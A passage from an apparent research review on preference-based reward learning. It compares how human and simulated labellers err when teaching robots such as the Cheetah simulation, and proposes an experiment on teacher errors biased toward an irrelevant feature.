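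People can also have much higher error rates on some robot tasks. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 100 answers per robot. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If those errors were random, each answer would convey at most 0.03 bits, and 100 answers about 3 bits, which hardly seems enough to specify a backflip. The students probably either made most of their mistakes on close pairs or had a different idea of a good backflip from the experts.

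Mistakes on close pairs may do little harm. Metcalf and colleagues found that training only on pairs that people largely agreed on did not meaningfully improve the agent's behaviour. They also found that human and simulated answers could lead to similar behaviour even when the answers did not closely agree.

This supports the idea that similarity causes human error, but people would guess on similar pairs, whereas Li's simulated teacher always gets them wrong. The small-margin teacher is less realistic because its errors depend on the learner's scores, which a person never sees. Early in training, a reward model may be unsure about pairs that any person could judge easily. The magnitude teacher depends on torques, which people can't see either, though they can see the jerky movement that large torques might cause. Li and colleagues chose these features from their own knowledge of the tasks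 and leave user studies to future work. Cheng and colleagues also call for simulated errors closer to human ones.

Unlike the teacher who leans towards red, none of Li's programmed teachers favours an irrelevant feature. Similarity between two segments doesn't favour either one, and a large difference in torque causes errors whichever segment is better. The experiments therefore show that structured errors can be harder to learn from, but they don't test whether a distracted teacher causes the reward model to learn a spurious feature.

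They also don't combine such errors with distractor inputs. For Cheetah, the network that compresses segments receives 1,150 numbers, which is exactly 50 steps of 17 state features and six action values, leaving no room for added distractors. Muslimani and colleagues added distractors but used a teacher that made no errors. Tien's Feeding experiment combined teacher errors with irrelevant inputs, but the errors did not depend on those inputs.

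A direct test could add one visible, slowly changing feature to Cheetah-run, such as floor brightness, and compare two teachers with the same error rate, one making random errors and the other erring only in favour of the brighter segment. With enough comparisons, brightness should have no effect on the learned reward under the first teacher and should increase it under the second.
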